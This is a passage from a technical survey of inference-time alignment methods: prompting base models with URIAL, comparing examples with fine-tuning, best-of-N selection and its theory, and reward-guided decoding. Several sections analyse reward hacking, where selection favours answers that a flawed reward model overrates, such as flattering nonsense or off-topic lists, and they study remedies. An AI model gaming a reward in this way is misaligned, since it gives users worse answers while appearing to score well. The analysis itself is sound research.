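Part of URIAL's success comes from its decoding settings, which control how each token is picked from the model's probabilities. The temperature T makes the chance of drawing a token proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the model's probability for that token. At T = 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, and at T = 0 it always takes the most likely token. The repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, to keep the model from getting stuck in a loop. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and a penalty of 1.15.

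With these settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench, against 7.00 with URIAL. Temperature mattered most. Sampling from the full distribution at T = 1 hurt even the prompted model, while the official aligned version did about equally well at every setting. It makes sense that a base model would be sensitive to temperature. If each token had a 2% chance of making the answer useless, a 150-token answer would go wrong about 95% of the time. Always choosing the most likely token avoids most of these errors, and fine-tuning seems to remove many of them from the distribution itself.

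But on some tests, good decoding can't replace examples. On AlpacaEval 2, the same base model had a length-controlled win rate of 2.9% without examples and 12.0% with one example from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers written by GPT-4-Turbo. Decoding settings may be enough to get a decent answer, but examples help much more when the answer has to beat one from GPT-4-Turbo, the reference model on that test.

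The rules at the start of the prompt made little difference to the scores on either turn. To find out what the examples contribute, Zhao and colleagues broke the link between questions and answers. They did this first with URIAL's three pairs, then with those three plus another three they had selected for good results. These are the first-turn scores.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
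|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

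With three examples, the answers alone worked almost as well as complete pairs. The base model seems to have learned mainly what an answer looks like, which doesn't require the questions. Mismatched pairs were worse than no examples, presumably because they set a pattern of answers unrelated to the questions. With six such pairs, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.13 on a scale that starts at 1. Random answers from the same category usually hurt performance less than answers from other categories, since at least their style suited the question.

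More examples help only up to a point. When Zhao and colleagues added random SkillMix examples, first-turn scores levelled off between 10 and 30 examples, and Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse beyond 100. Choosing examples carefully was more efficient. They tried 100 candidates as a fourth example for URIAL, and the best one raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61. The next two added only 0.20 together. They picked these examples by their MT-Bench scores, which probably inflates the gains. On AlpacaEval 2, the same fourth example raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 7.3% to 8.6%, but the one they chose for Mistral-7B-v0.2 lowered that model's rate from 8.2% to 7.5%.

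This plateau does not occur on every task. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on Banking77, where the task is to sort bank customers' queries into categories. The model was close to chance with one to five examples per category and was still improving between 50 and 70, although the official aligned version did much better. Each new classification example gives the model more information about the boundaries between categories, whereas a thirtieth polite answer about an unrelated subject adds very little to the first twenty-nine.

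Adding two-turn examples to the prompt partly fixed the poor second-turn performance. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write follow-up questions and answers for SkillMix examples. They added three of these conversations to URIAL, under a heading that separated them from the single-turn examples. The second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.71 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.55 to 6.31 for Mistral-7B-v0.2, which closed about half the gap to the official versions. Using six conversations did not help further.

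### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

The official versions were trained on far more data than a handful of examples, so comparing them with URIAL cannot show whether prompting uses its examples well. Zhao and colleagues therefore used random samples from SkillMix both as prompts and as training data for SFT. The samples ranged from 3 examples to all 4,000, but the models' context windows limited prompts to about 50 examples for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 250 for Llama-3.1-8B.

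Prompting did surprisingly well on the first turn of a conversation. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting and SFT performed almost identically up to 50 examples, after which SFT kept improving. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was ahead from 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt. Someone with twenty good examples therefore loses little by putting them in a prompt instead of training on them, if each conversation has only one turn.

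The results reversed on the second turn. SFT improved with more data and nearly matched the official version for Mistral-7B-v0.2, even though all the training examples were single-turn. Prompting got worse as the number of examples grew, and eventually scored below the base model given no examples. A model trained on single-turn answers seems to learn something about answering in general, whereas a prompted model copies the pattern in its examples, where every conversation ends after one answer.

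Data quality affected both methods. With examples from Evol-Instruct, a larger but less carefully made dataset, prompting and SFT both scored clearly lower than with SkillMix.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much each method changes the model's predictions. They fed 25 SkillMix answers to Mistral-7B-v0.2 token by token and calculated the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities with and without the URIAL prompt. The divergence was substantial only for the first few tokens, then fell to about zero. SFT on three examples changed the probabilities throughout the answer, and SFT on 4,000 changed them more.

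This helps to explain why the gains from prompting level off. Base models continue well from a good opening, so the prompt adds little after the first few tokens. More examples can make a good opening more likely, but they do not change how the model continues a calculation or a piece of code. The experiment is small. It also gave the model good answers to continue, so it may understate how much the prompt helps when the model writes on its own.

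### Whether aligned models know more

A prompted base model might do worse than an aligned model because it lacks information the aligned model has, or because a general prompt does not draw out the right information for a particular question. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tried to distinguish these explanations by making base models imitate aligned ones. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, with 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 other open-ended questions.

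The first question was whether alignment had removed anything useful. When a base model's answer contained information that the aligned answer lacked, the base model's answer was usually unhelpful. Aligned answers were longer and often combined points that the base model spread across several samples.

They then gave Llama 2 increasingly specific prompts and took five answers to each question. They measured how closely the best of the five matched an answer from the chat version by the share of word stems the two had in common, and had GPT-4 mark the answers for helpfulness. These are the results for the disputed topics.

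| Prompt for the base model | Closest match to the chat version | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.11 | 2.21 |
| URIAL | 0.24 | 4.00 |
| URIAL's questions, with answers by the chat version | 0.26 | 4.29 |
| Similar questions, with answers by the chat version | 0.27 | 4.41 |
| URIAL's questions and chat answers, with summaries, plus a summary of the chat version's answer to the new question | 0.31 | 4.38 |

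Two answers from the chat version to the same question had an average similarity of 0.36. On the other 50 questions, the base model reached 0.33 with the summaries, and the chat version reached 0.34. Lake and colleagues concluded that prompting can recover the behaviour of aligned models, which they took as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

The comparison favors the base model because it sets the best of five answers against an average. Averaging over all five answers lowers the figure for disputed topics from 0.31 to 0.25. The summary also gives the model much of the answer's content. The comparison shows that a base model can write such an answer when it is told what to include, but a user with a new question has no such summary. The questions left out coding and rewriting tasks, so we learn little about the areas where URIAL is weakest.

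Still, the results suggest that missing knowledge is not the main problem on open-ended questions. Most of the improvement in helpfulness came from URIAL's general style, and examples closer to the question added less. The chat version remained ahead, at 4.78.

### Better examples and rewritten questions

URIAL can be refined by finding out which styles of example help. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) measured how much each candidate example raised or lowered a base model's scores, and had GPT-4o rewrite the best ones. Rewriting examples of ordinary questions to be longer, warmer and more clearly structured raised their average benefit from 0.18 to 1.02 points. These styles did little for safety, which needed an example of a refusal that also offered useful advice.

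Helpful examples and refusals then had to share the limited space in the prompt. With three helpful examples, Mistral-7b scored 4.42 for depth and 4.13 for safety. Replacing one of them with a refusal raised safety to 4.89 and lowered depth to 4.16. A fixed prompt includes the refusal in every conversation, even harmless ones. Average scores changed little from URIAL's, rising from 4.50 to 4.60 for Mistral-7b and from 4.15 to 4.16 for Llama-2-7b, and falling from 3.51 to 3.48 for OLMo-7B.

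In-context DPO uses the examples a second time, to choose between answers. Song, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *ICDPO*, drew several answers from the prompted model and kept the one with the highest

S = log[ p(y|d, x) / p(y|x) ]

This score has the same form as the reward in DPO, but with the prompted model in place of the trained one. An answer scores highly if the examples made it much more likely. The method needs no reward model or training, but it relies on the examples being good.

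With examples written by Llama-2-chat, in-context DPO closed about 91% of the harmlessness gap between the base model Llama-2-7B and its chat version, but only 74% of the helpfulness gap, as scored by a separate reward model. Song, Fan and colleagues suggest that harmlessness may need only a change of style, while helpfulness needs more content. Retrieving examples similar to each question also helped, most of all for the weakest model, LLaMA-7B, whose overall score rose from 25.6 to 50.2. Lin found that fixed examples beat retrieved ones, but Lin's retrieved examples came from mixed datasets, whereas an aligned model wrote all the examples here, so relevance probably helps once the style is right.

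Prompt rewriting changes the user's question instead of adding examples. *P-Aligner* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to do this. To make the training data, GPT-4 rewrote 10,000 instructions in many ways, Llama-3.1-8B answered each version three times, and a reward model scored the answers against the original instruction. DPO then trained the small model to prefer the best rewrites to the worst. Only the small model needs training, so the method also works with closed large models such as GPT-4-turbo.

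The table shows how often a judge preferred answers from the base model Llama-3.1-8B to answers from GPT-4o on four sets of instructions. BPO is an earlier rewriting model, whose training data followed less explicit principles.

| Method | Vicuna | Self-Instruct | Dolly | BPO test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| BPO | 3.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| P-Aligner | 6.3% | 22.2% | 37.0% | 27.5% |
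| URIAL | 5.0% | 14.7% | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| URIAL and P-Aligner | 5.0% | 20.2% | 40.0% | 32.5% |

P-Aligner alone beat URIAL on all four sets, and adding URIAL to it helped on only two. A rewritten question can specify the details that a good answer needs, which URIAL's three fixed examples cannot do. Even so, the base model lost most of its comparisons with GPT-4o on every set.

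## Choosing the best of several answers

A good prompt makes good answers more likely, but any single answer can still be bad. Best-of-N sampling draws several answers and keeps one:

1. Draw N answers to the prompt x independently from the model.
2. Score each answer y with a reward model, r(x,y).
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

Best-of-N works without training the language model or accessing its weights, so it can be used with any service that returns text. Developers can often use an existing reward model instead of collecting preference data, but they have to generate N answers for each one the user sees. In-context DPO is a version of best-of-N that scores answers using the prompted model itself.

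### Finding a good answer and recognising it

If 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are good, the chance that N samples include at least one good answer is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 15% for N = 16, 47% for N = 64 and 95% for N = 300. If only one answer in a million is good, 64 samples include one about 0.006% of the time. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely, so it depends heavily on coverage, meaning how often the model already produces good answers.

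The reward model must then give the good answer the highest score. Drawing more answers also produces more of the rare ones that the reward model overrates. In the moon-landing example, the model gives a clear explanation (reward 2) 5% of the time and flattering nonsense 0.1% of the time. The nonsense is worth 0, but the reward model scores it 6.

| N | Returns the clear explanation | Returns the nonsense | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
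|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 55.1% | 1.6% | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| 64 | 90.3% | 6.2% | 2.21 | 1.84 |
| 256 | 77.4% | 22.6% | 2.90 | 1.55 |
| 1,024 | 35.9% | 64.1% | 4.56 | 0.72 |

As N grows, the score keeps rising, but the true reward peaks at about N = 64 and then falls. This is reward hacking, even though nobody has trained the model to get high scores. With 1,024 draws, a high-scoring nonsense answer will probably turn up at least once, and it will be selected whenever it does.

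### The best that any selection method can do

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how close selection can get to the best possible answers. It considers every method that draws answers from a starting model, looks up their probabilities and scores them with an imperfect reward model r̂. The starting model can be a base model or an aligned one.

They compare each method with a target, an ideal way of answering that earns a high true reward r. The regret is the target's average true reward minus the method's. How small it can be depends on two quantities. The first is the coverage coefficient, which measures how much more likely the target makes its answers than the starting model does:

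C = average of π_target(y|x) / π_start(y|x), over answers y from the target

The second is the squared reward error:

ε² = average of (r̂(x,y) − r(x,y))², over answers y from the starting model

Huang and colleagues proved that for every method, and for any achievable coverage limit C of 16 or more, there is a problem on which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

For example, suppose the target is a random pick from the best 1% of the starting model's answers. Each of these answers becomes 100 times as likely, so C = 100. The floor on regret is then ¼ · 10 · ε, or 2.5 times the root-mean-square reward error ε. If ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the regret is at least 0.25.

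The square root appears because errors can be concentrated where they matter most. The squared error averages ε² over all answers, but all of it could fall on the best 1%. The average there would be 100ε², so a typical error on those answers would be 10ε.

This worst-case bound shows that a problem this hard exists for each method, but it does not predict the regret on a particular prompt. In the moon-landing example, ε² is 0.001 · 6² = 0.036, and C is 1/0.05 = 20 if the target always gives the clear explanation. The formula gives 0.21, but best-of-64 falls only 0.16 short of the ideal reward of 2. Still, the bound shows that more draws and better selection cannot always make up for a poor reward model or poor coverage.

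For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues proved an upper bound on regret of C/N + ε·√N, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks as N grows, because the draws are more likely to include an answer as good as the target's. The second term grows, because the draws also include more answers that the reward model overrates. Even with the best N, the regret can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the floor is proportional to ε. If the error is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

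Best-of-N can match the floor's dependence on ε if no single answer is much more likely under the target than under the starting model. In the best-1% example, the ratio is 100 for every answer, so its maximum equals its average. But a target might put 1% of its probability on answers that it makes 1,000 times as likely, and otherwise resemble the starting model. The average ratio is then only about 11, but the maximum is 1,000. Best-of-N needs a large N to find those rare answers, which also increases the risk of reward hacking.

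### Reward hacking on maths problems, and a remedy

Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, where the true reward is whether the final number is correct. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem and applied best-of-N to random subsets. With OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, the chosen answer's score kept rising as N grew, but accuracy rose at first and then fell.

Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, is more cautious about high scores. It gives each answer a weight,

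w(y) = max(0, (r̂(x,y) − λ) / β)

and uses the weights to choose an answer:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the λ that makes their average weight equal to 1.
3. Go through the answers, accepting each with probability w(y)/M, where M is the weight of an answer with the highest possible score. Return the first one accepted.

A larger β keeps the result closer to the starting model. The weights come from an objective like that of RLHF, but with a χ² penalty instead of a KL penalty. This change strongly affects rare answers with very high scores, because w(y) rises linearly with the score rather than exponentially, as the RLHF weight exp(r/β) does.

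In the moon-landing example with β = 0.05 and many draws, InferenceTimePessimism returns the clear explanation about 90% of the time and the nonsense about 10% of the time. These shares stay about the same as N grows, whereas best-of-1,024 returns the clear explanation only 36% of the time. Exponential weights return the clear explanation at most about 17% of the time for any β, because a β small enough to give it much weight gives the nonsense even more.

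With the right β, the method's regret is at most a constant times the floor. For any fixed β, more draws cannot push the regret above a set limit. But the right β depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single answer, with N = 8,192. ARMO-RM is a larger reward model, built on Llama-3-8B.

| Starting model | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimism |
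|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

Pessimism prevented the loss with the weak reward model but reduced the gain with the better one. The comparison favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for it but did not tune N for best-of-N. With a well-chosen N, the two methods did about equally well. The theory predicts this for answers that are simply right or wrong, where the average and maximum coverage ratios are the same. Switching to the better reward model helped far more than changing the selection rule.

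### Average reward and win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N than the earlier paper, which Block also worked on. They judged a method by its win rate, the chance that its answer beats a fresh answer from the starting model, with ties counting as half. They argue that win rate suits open-ended questions better because people usually compare answers and rarely give them a meaningful number.

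They also measured the reward model's error differently, by how often it ranks two answers in the opposite order from the true reward. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the ranking, and best-of-N uses only the ranking. Under these definitions, they proved that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so no other method that draws and scores answers can guarantee a much better win rate.

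This is consistent with the earlier result, because rare, excellent answers can raise the average reward far more than the win rate. A random pick from the best 1% of answers has a win rate of 99.5%. Even the best possible answer can add only half a percentage point to this, however much better it is, but it could raise the average reward enormously. Huang and colleagues' proof that best-of-N is suboptimal relies on rare answers of this kind. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and both papers find that best-of-N is near-optimal if N is well chosen.

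Best-of-N can still hack the reward under the win-rate measure if N is too large. Sriraman and Block's solution draws N answers, ranks them by score and returns a random one from the top 1/M. With M = 20 in the moon-landing example, the top 5% consists of 4.9 percentage points of clear explanations and 0.1 percentage points of nonsense, so the method returns nonsense about 2% of the time even with a huge N. The developer has to choose M instead of N, but extra draws no longer do harm. Sriraman and Block also proved that InferenceTimePessimism can have a much larger win-rate shortfall than this rule. Their paper includes no experiments.

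Win rate is the natural measure for chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2, but these use a strong model such as GPT-4-Turbo as the opponent. Against such an opponent, the guarantee weakens by a factor of L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability of giving an answer to the starting model's. For a base model, L could be very large. Win rate is also a poor measure of safety, because a dangerous reply counts as one loss, the same as a slightly dull one.

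### Choosing N from past answers

Both theories leave the developer to choose N or a similar setting. The developer cannot use the reward model's scores to make this choice, because they rise with N even when the answers get worse. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, showed how to estimate the right N from a log of past answers. The log needs only one answer per prompt, with its true outcome, such as whether the user was satisfied. The method also samples extra answers to each prompt, but these answers need no labels.

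It uses the fact that best-of-N changes an answer's probability by an amount that depends only on its rank. If an answer scores higher than a share F of the starting model's answers, and there are no ties, best-of-N multiplies its probability by

N · F^(N−1)

With N = 16, an answer that scores higher than 99% of the others becomes about 14 times as likely, while a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The extra draws are enough to estimate F, the fraction of answers that score lower, so the method works even if the owner doesn't reveal any of the model's probabilities.

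The estimate for each N starts with a second model's predictions of how good the chosen answers would be. It then corrects these predictions using the true outcomes in the log, weighted by the formula above. On a simulated problem with N = 256, the predictions alone were wrong by 0.369 on average, and the corrected estimate by 0.003. The estimates get less precise as N grows, because a few high-ranking answers in the log receive most of the weight.

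Schweisthal and colleagues propose two rules for choosing N. Value Maximization picks the N with the highest estimated value. Safe Improvement calculates, for each N, a cautious lower limit on the improvement over a single answer and picks the N with the highest limit. If no limit is above zero, it uses N = 1. With enough logged data, the chance that this rule does worse than a single answer stays below a level the developer sets, such as 5%.

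They tested the rules on GSM8K with three models, including Qwen3.5-4B, and again found that OASST's scores rose with N while accuracy peaked and then fell. For Qwen3.5-4B, always using N = 256 often gave worse results than a single answer. Both rules did much better, and Safe Improvement made fewer harmful choices than Value Maximization. But both rules choose one N for all prompts, although the best N probably varies between prompts.

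### Preferences that no single score can represent

Best-of-N assumes that a single number can represent how good an answer is, but a group's preferences can make this impossible. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A score that matched these majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is a contradiction.

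*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) replaces the score with a preference model, which estimates the probability that people prefer one answer to another. Its Best-of-Nash method draws N answers, compares every pair, and finds a Nash equilibrium, which is a mixture of the answers that no single answer beats more than half the time on average. It then picks an answer at random from that mixture. In the example, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, finds an approximate equilibrium through repeated small adjustments, which is faster for large N. Both methods need about N²/2 comparisons, or 2,016 for 64 answers.

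Hosseini and colleagues tested the methods on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained with SFT. The table shows how often a judging model preferred its answers to the datasets' reference answers, with draws counting as half. The last row shows a simpler rule that uses the same comparisons and picks the answer with the best average result against the others.

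| Method, N = 64 | TLDR (summaries) | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |
| Best average result | 72.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |

Most of the improvement came from comparing many answers, and the equilibrium added little. In 73.8% of the samples that Hosseini and colleagues checked, the answer with the best average result beat every other answer, so all the methods would have chosen it. In a separate test on HelpSteer2 with 128 answers, Best-of-Nash won 68% of the time, ordinary best-of-N 64%, and a single answer 47%. If this test also used about 100 prompts, the four-point difference between the first two could easily be due to chance.

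They also proved that both methods are optimal up to a constant, but the guarantee means little for real text. The possible shortfall is proportional to ε · C_uni, where ε is now the preference model's error and C_uni is the largest coverage coefficient that any target could have. C_uni is at least 1 divided by the probability of the rarest possible answer, so it is extremely large even for answers of moderate length. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can recover good answers that the starting model almost never gives, and that such cases still require fine-tuning.

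### Drafts from a smaller model

*Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) speeds up selection by having a small model write most of the candidates. It builds on soft best-of-N, which picks each answer with a probability proportional to exp(r/β) instead of always taking the top one. As N grows, the distribution of chosen answers approaches π⋆, the ideal aligned model from the RLHF formula.

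To get the large model's version of π⋆ from a small model's drafts, they adjust the reward:

r̃ = r + β · log[π_large(y|x) / π_small(y|x)]

The adjustment favours drafts to which the large model assigns a higher probability than the small one does. It works because π_small · exp(r̃/β) equals π_large · exp(r/β). The large model can calculate the probability of a finished draft in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it one token at a time.

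The method builds a solution one reasoning step at a time:

1. The small model drafts N versions of the next step.
2. A reward model that can score unfinished solutions rates them, and the method calculates r̃ for each.
3. Soft best-of-N picks one of the drafts using r̃.
4. If the chosen draft's r̃ is below a threshold, the large model writes N versions itself, and soft best-of-N picks one of those using r.

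With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and N = 16, the method accepted about 92% of the small model's steps. It produced 0.83 steps per second, compared with 0.55 for soft best-of-N with the large model alone. Its solutions had slightly more steps, so the time per problem fell by only about 26%. Its accuracy was about 3% lower (relative) than soft best-of-N with the large model alone, but higher than with the small model alone.

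Geuter and colleagues proved that steps 1 to 3 approach π⋆ as N grows. But with the β they used (0.05 in this notation) and rewards up to 1, their formula requires more than 10¹⁷ drafts per step to guarantee a KL divergence of at most 1. The evidence that the method works well at N = 16 therefore comes only from experiments, all on maths and science questions, so its effect on harmlessness is unknown. The adjusted reward can also make the method reject a correct step from the small model, as it did in one example because the large model would have worded the step very differently.

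## Steering each token with a reward

Best-of-N scores an answer only once it is finished, so a mistake partway through can waste a whole candidate. Reward-guided decoding uses the reward while the model is writing to raise the probability of tokens that are likely to lead to a good answer. It usually produces only one answer, but it needs the model's next-token probabilities, which many closed services don't provide.

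### One guided step

Let s be the prompt plus the part of the answer written so far, and z a possible next token. The value V(s,z) is the average reward that the finished answer will get if the model adds z and then continues. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, proved that the best next-token probabilities are

p(z|s) = p_base(z|s) · exp(w · V(s,z)) / Z(s)

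"Best" here means the highest value after subtracting a KL penalty for that one token. The weight w sets the steering strength and corresponds to 1/β in the RLHF formula. Z(s) is easy to compute because it sums over tokens, whereas Z(x) in the RLHF formula sums over all possible answers.

Suppose a user asks for help with fraud, and the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4. "Sure" has a value of 0, "Sorry" has a value of 1, and w = 1. The weight of "Sure" is then 0.6 · e⁰ = 0.6, and the weight of "Sorry" is 0.4 · e¹ = 1.09. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64, so the model is now more likely to start with "Sorry". At w = 3, the probability of "Sorry" would be 0.93.

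A token's value is hard to know because it depends on the rest of the answer. Mudgal and colleagues define it by assuming that the base model writes the rest without guidance, although guided decoding steers those later tokens too. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong. After token A, the base model's answer gets a reward of 6 half the time and −6 the other half, so A has a value of 0. After token B, it always gets 4. Guided decoding therefore prefers B, although only A can lead to the answer with a reward of 6.

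Whether B is a mistake depends on how strongly the later tokens are steered. Reproducing the ideal aligned model π⋆ exactly requires replacing V with β · log(average of exp(r/β)), where the average is over the base model's continuations. For A this comes to 5.3 at β = 1, which beats B's 4, but only 1.7 at β = 10. Steering at β = 1 is strong enough to avoid A's bad ending, but at β = 10 it mostly isn't. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the key challenge for these methods as the lack of access to the value under optimal decoding.

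### Reward models and unfinished answers

The obvious way to estimate the value is to score the unfinished answer with a reward model, but these scores can be arbitrary because developers train reward models on complete answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved this in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. For example, a reward model could fit its training data perfectly and still score every unfinished answer as 0. It would then have no effect on decoding until the last token.

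Real reward models are only slightly better than this. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, cut both to the same length and checked whether a reward model still scored the preferred answer higher. It did so 57% of the time at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing.

Part of the problem is that openings contain little information about which full answer is better. When GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judged the openings, they picked the one from the preferred answer less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. Reward models agreed with these two judges more than 65% of the time at every length. So a reward model can often identify the opening that reads better, but this is a poor guide to which full answer will be better.

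### Scoring the prefix anyway

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, used an ordinary reward model on partial answers in spite of this. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Take the k most likely next tokens, typically 10.
2. Append each one to the text so far and score the result with the reward model.
3. Add w times this score to the language model's own score for the token.
4. Add the token with the highest total to the answer.

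Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on LLaMA-7B after SFT on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF. The average reward was 19.56% higher than when the model always took its most likely token, and GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer at least as good on 64.33% of 300 prompts. The higher reward is weak evidence of better answers, because the same reward model steered and scored them. Even this reward fell when w was too large, and the similarity between answer and prompt fell too. Khanov and colleagues suspect that heavy steering favours short-term reward over the answer as a whole.

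*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of such a failure, in which the prompt asks for JavaScript code to convert the decimal number 31 to binary. The ARGS answer is a numbered list of further exercises, such as converting an octal number to decimal, and contains no code. GPT-3's answer to the moon-landing prompt had the same fault. Each step of such a list may score reasonably well even though the list doesn't answer the prompt.

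### Looking further ahead

Mudgal and colleagues train a separate model, a prefix scorer, to predict the value. They sample answers from the base model, score each finished answer, and train the scorer to predict that final reward from every prefix of the answer. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average, so with enough answers the scorer learns the value. A second version relies on a prefix's value being equal to the average value one token later, which lets it learn from a fixed set of answers.

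The scorer can also choose between blocks of text. The model drafts K continuations, each M tokens long, keeps the one with the highest value, and continues from it. This method matched the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates. To see why, suppose an answer has four blocks and each block has a one-in-four chance of being good. Only one answer in 256 is good throughout, so best-of-8 finds one about 3% of the time. If the scorer recognises good blocks, choosing among eight candidates for each block succeeds about 66% of the time and generates the same number of tokens.

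Chakraborty and colleagues score only complete answers. For each of ten candidate tokens, an already aligned model writes the rest of the answer, and an ordinary reward model scores the whole text. The aligned model's continuations are also closer than the base model's to what a guided model would write. GPT-4 rated the results at least as good as those of ARGS on 68–87% of prompts, and at least as good as those of a simplified version of controlled decoding that has no trained scorer on 65–67%.

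However, looking ahead at every token takes a great deal of computation. For a 100-token answer with ten candidates at each position and continuations of 50 tokens on average, the aligned model generates about 50,000 tokens. Each candidate's score also depends heavily on chance, because it comes from a single continuation. And since the candidate tokens come from the aligned model too, Transfer Q* is more a way to improve an already aligned model than a replacement for alignment training.

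Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, reduce the number of scores by judging whole segments. Their method, CARDS, works as follows:

1. The model writes until its uncertainty about the next token exceeds a threshold, or until the segment reaches a limit such as 32 tokens.
2. A reward model scores the answer so far, including the new segment.
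3. If the score is above a target, the method keeps the segment. Otherwise it keeps it with probability exp((score − target)/β), and if it rejects it, the model writes another.

With β = 0.5, a segment that scores one point below the target has a 14% chance of staying. The target rises as the answer gets longer, because longer prefixes tend to score higher.

The segments end where the model is uncertain because a model is usually confident within a phrase and less certain about how to start the next one. Li and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model ranked answers cut at these points almost as accurately as complete answers, and better than answers cut at fixed lengths, presumably because a finished clause is easier to judge than half of one. They report about 70% less decoding time than existing methods. But an answer can still go wrong after a complete phrase, so cutting at these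 points only partly fixes the problem.

### Training a scorer on partial answers

A more direct solution is to train the reward model on partial answers. In 2024, Rashid and colleagues cut both answers in each preference pair to every possible length and assumed that the preferred answer also had the better opening. With enough data, the difference in score between two openings then reflects how often answers that start with one are preferred to answers that start with the other.

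Rashid and colleagues later showed that their own method can give a good opening a low score just because many bad answers in the dataset begin the same way. Suppose an excellent answer and two poor ones share an opening, and a mediocre answer begins differently. The mediocre answer loses to the excellent one but beats both poor ones, so its opening comes from the winner in two comparisons out of three and gets the higher score.

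Xie and colleagues also train on cut pairs, but they check them with a strong reward model. They discard a pair if this model scores the other opening higher, and give more weight to pairs on which it is confident. They used the new scorer in several methods with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on HH-RLHF. The table shows how often the resulting answers were at least as good as the model's ordinary ones.

| Method | Original reward model | Partial-answer scorer |
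|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| CARDS | 62.3% | 66.3% |
| Search over blocks of tokens | 68.0% | 74.3% |
| Best-of-64 | 71.7% | 77.7% |

ARGS relies most on scores for partial answers, yet it gained the least. Best-of-64, which scores only finished answers, gained six points. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from a better reward model in general rather than from better scores for partial answers.

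FaRMA, a 2025 method by Rashid and colleagues, values a partial answer by its best possible ending instead of its average one. They train the scorer so that the value of a partial answer equals the highest value among all its one-token extensions. The scorer rates every token in the vocabulary in one pass, whereas ARGS needs a separate pass for each candidate. On a summarisation task, this cut the average generation time from 19.4 seconds to 2.99. However, if the base model would write the best ending only one time in a million, a high value steers it towards an answer it will almost certainly not finish well.

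### Rewards for single tokens

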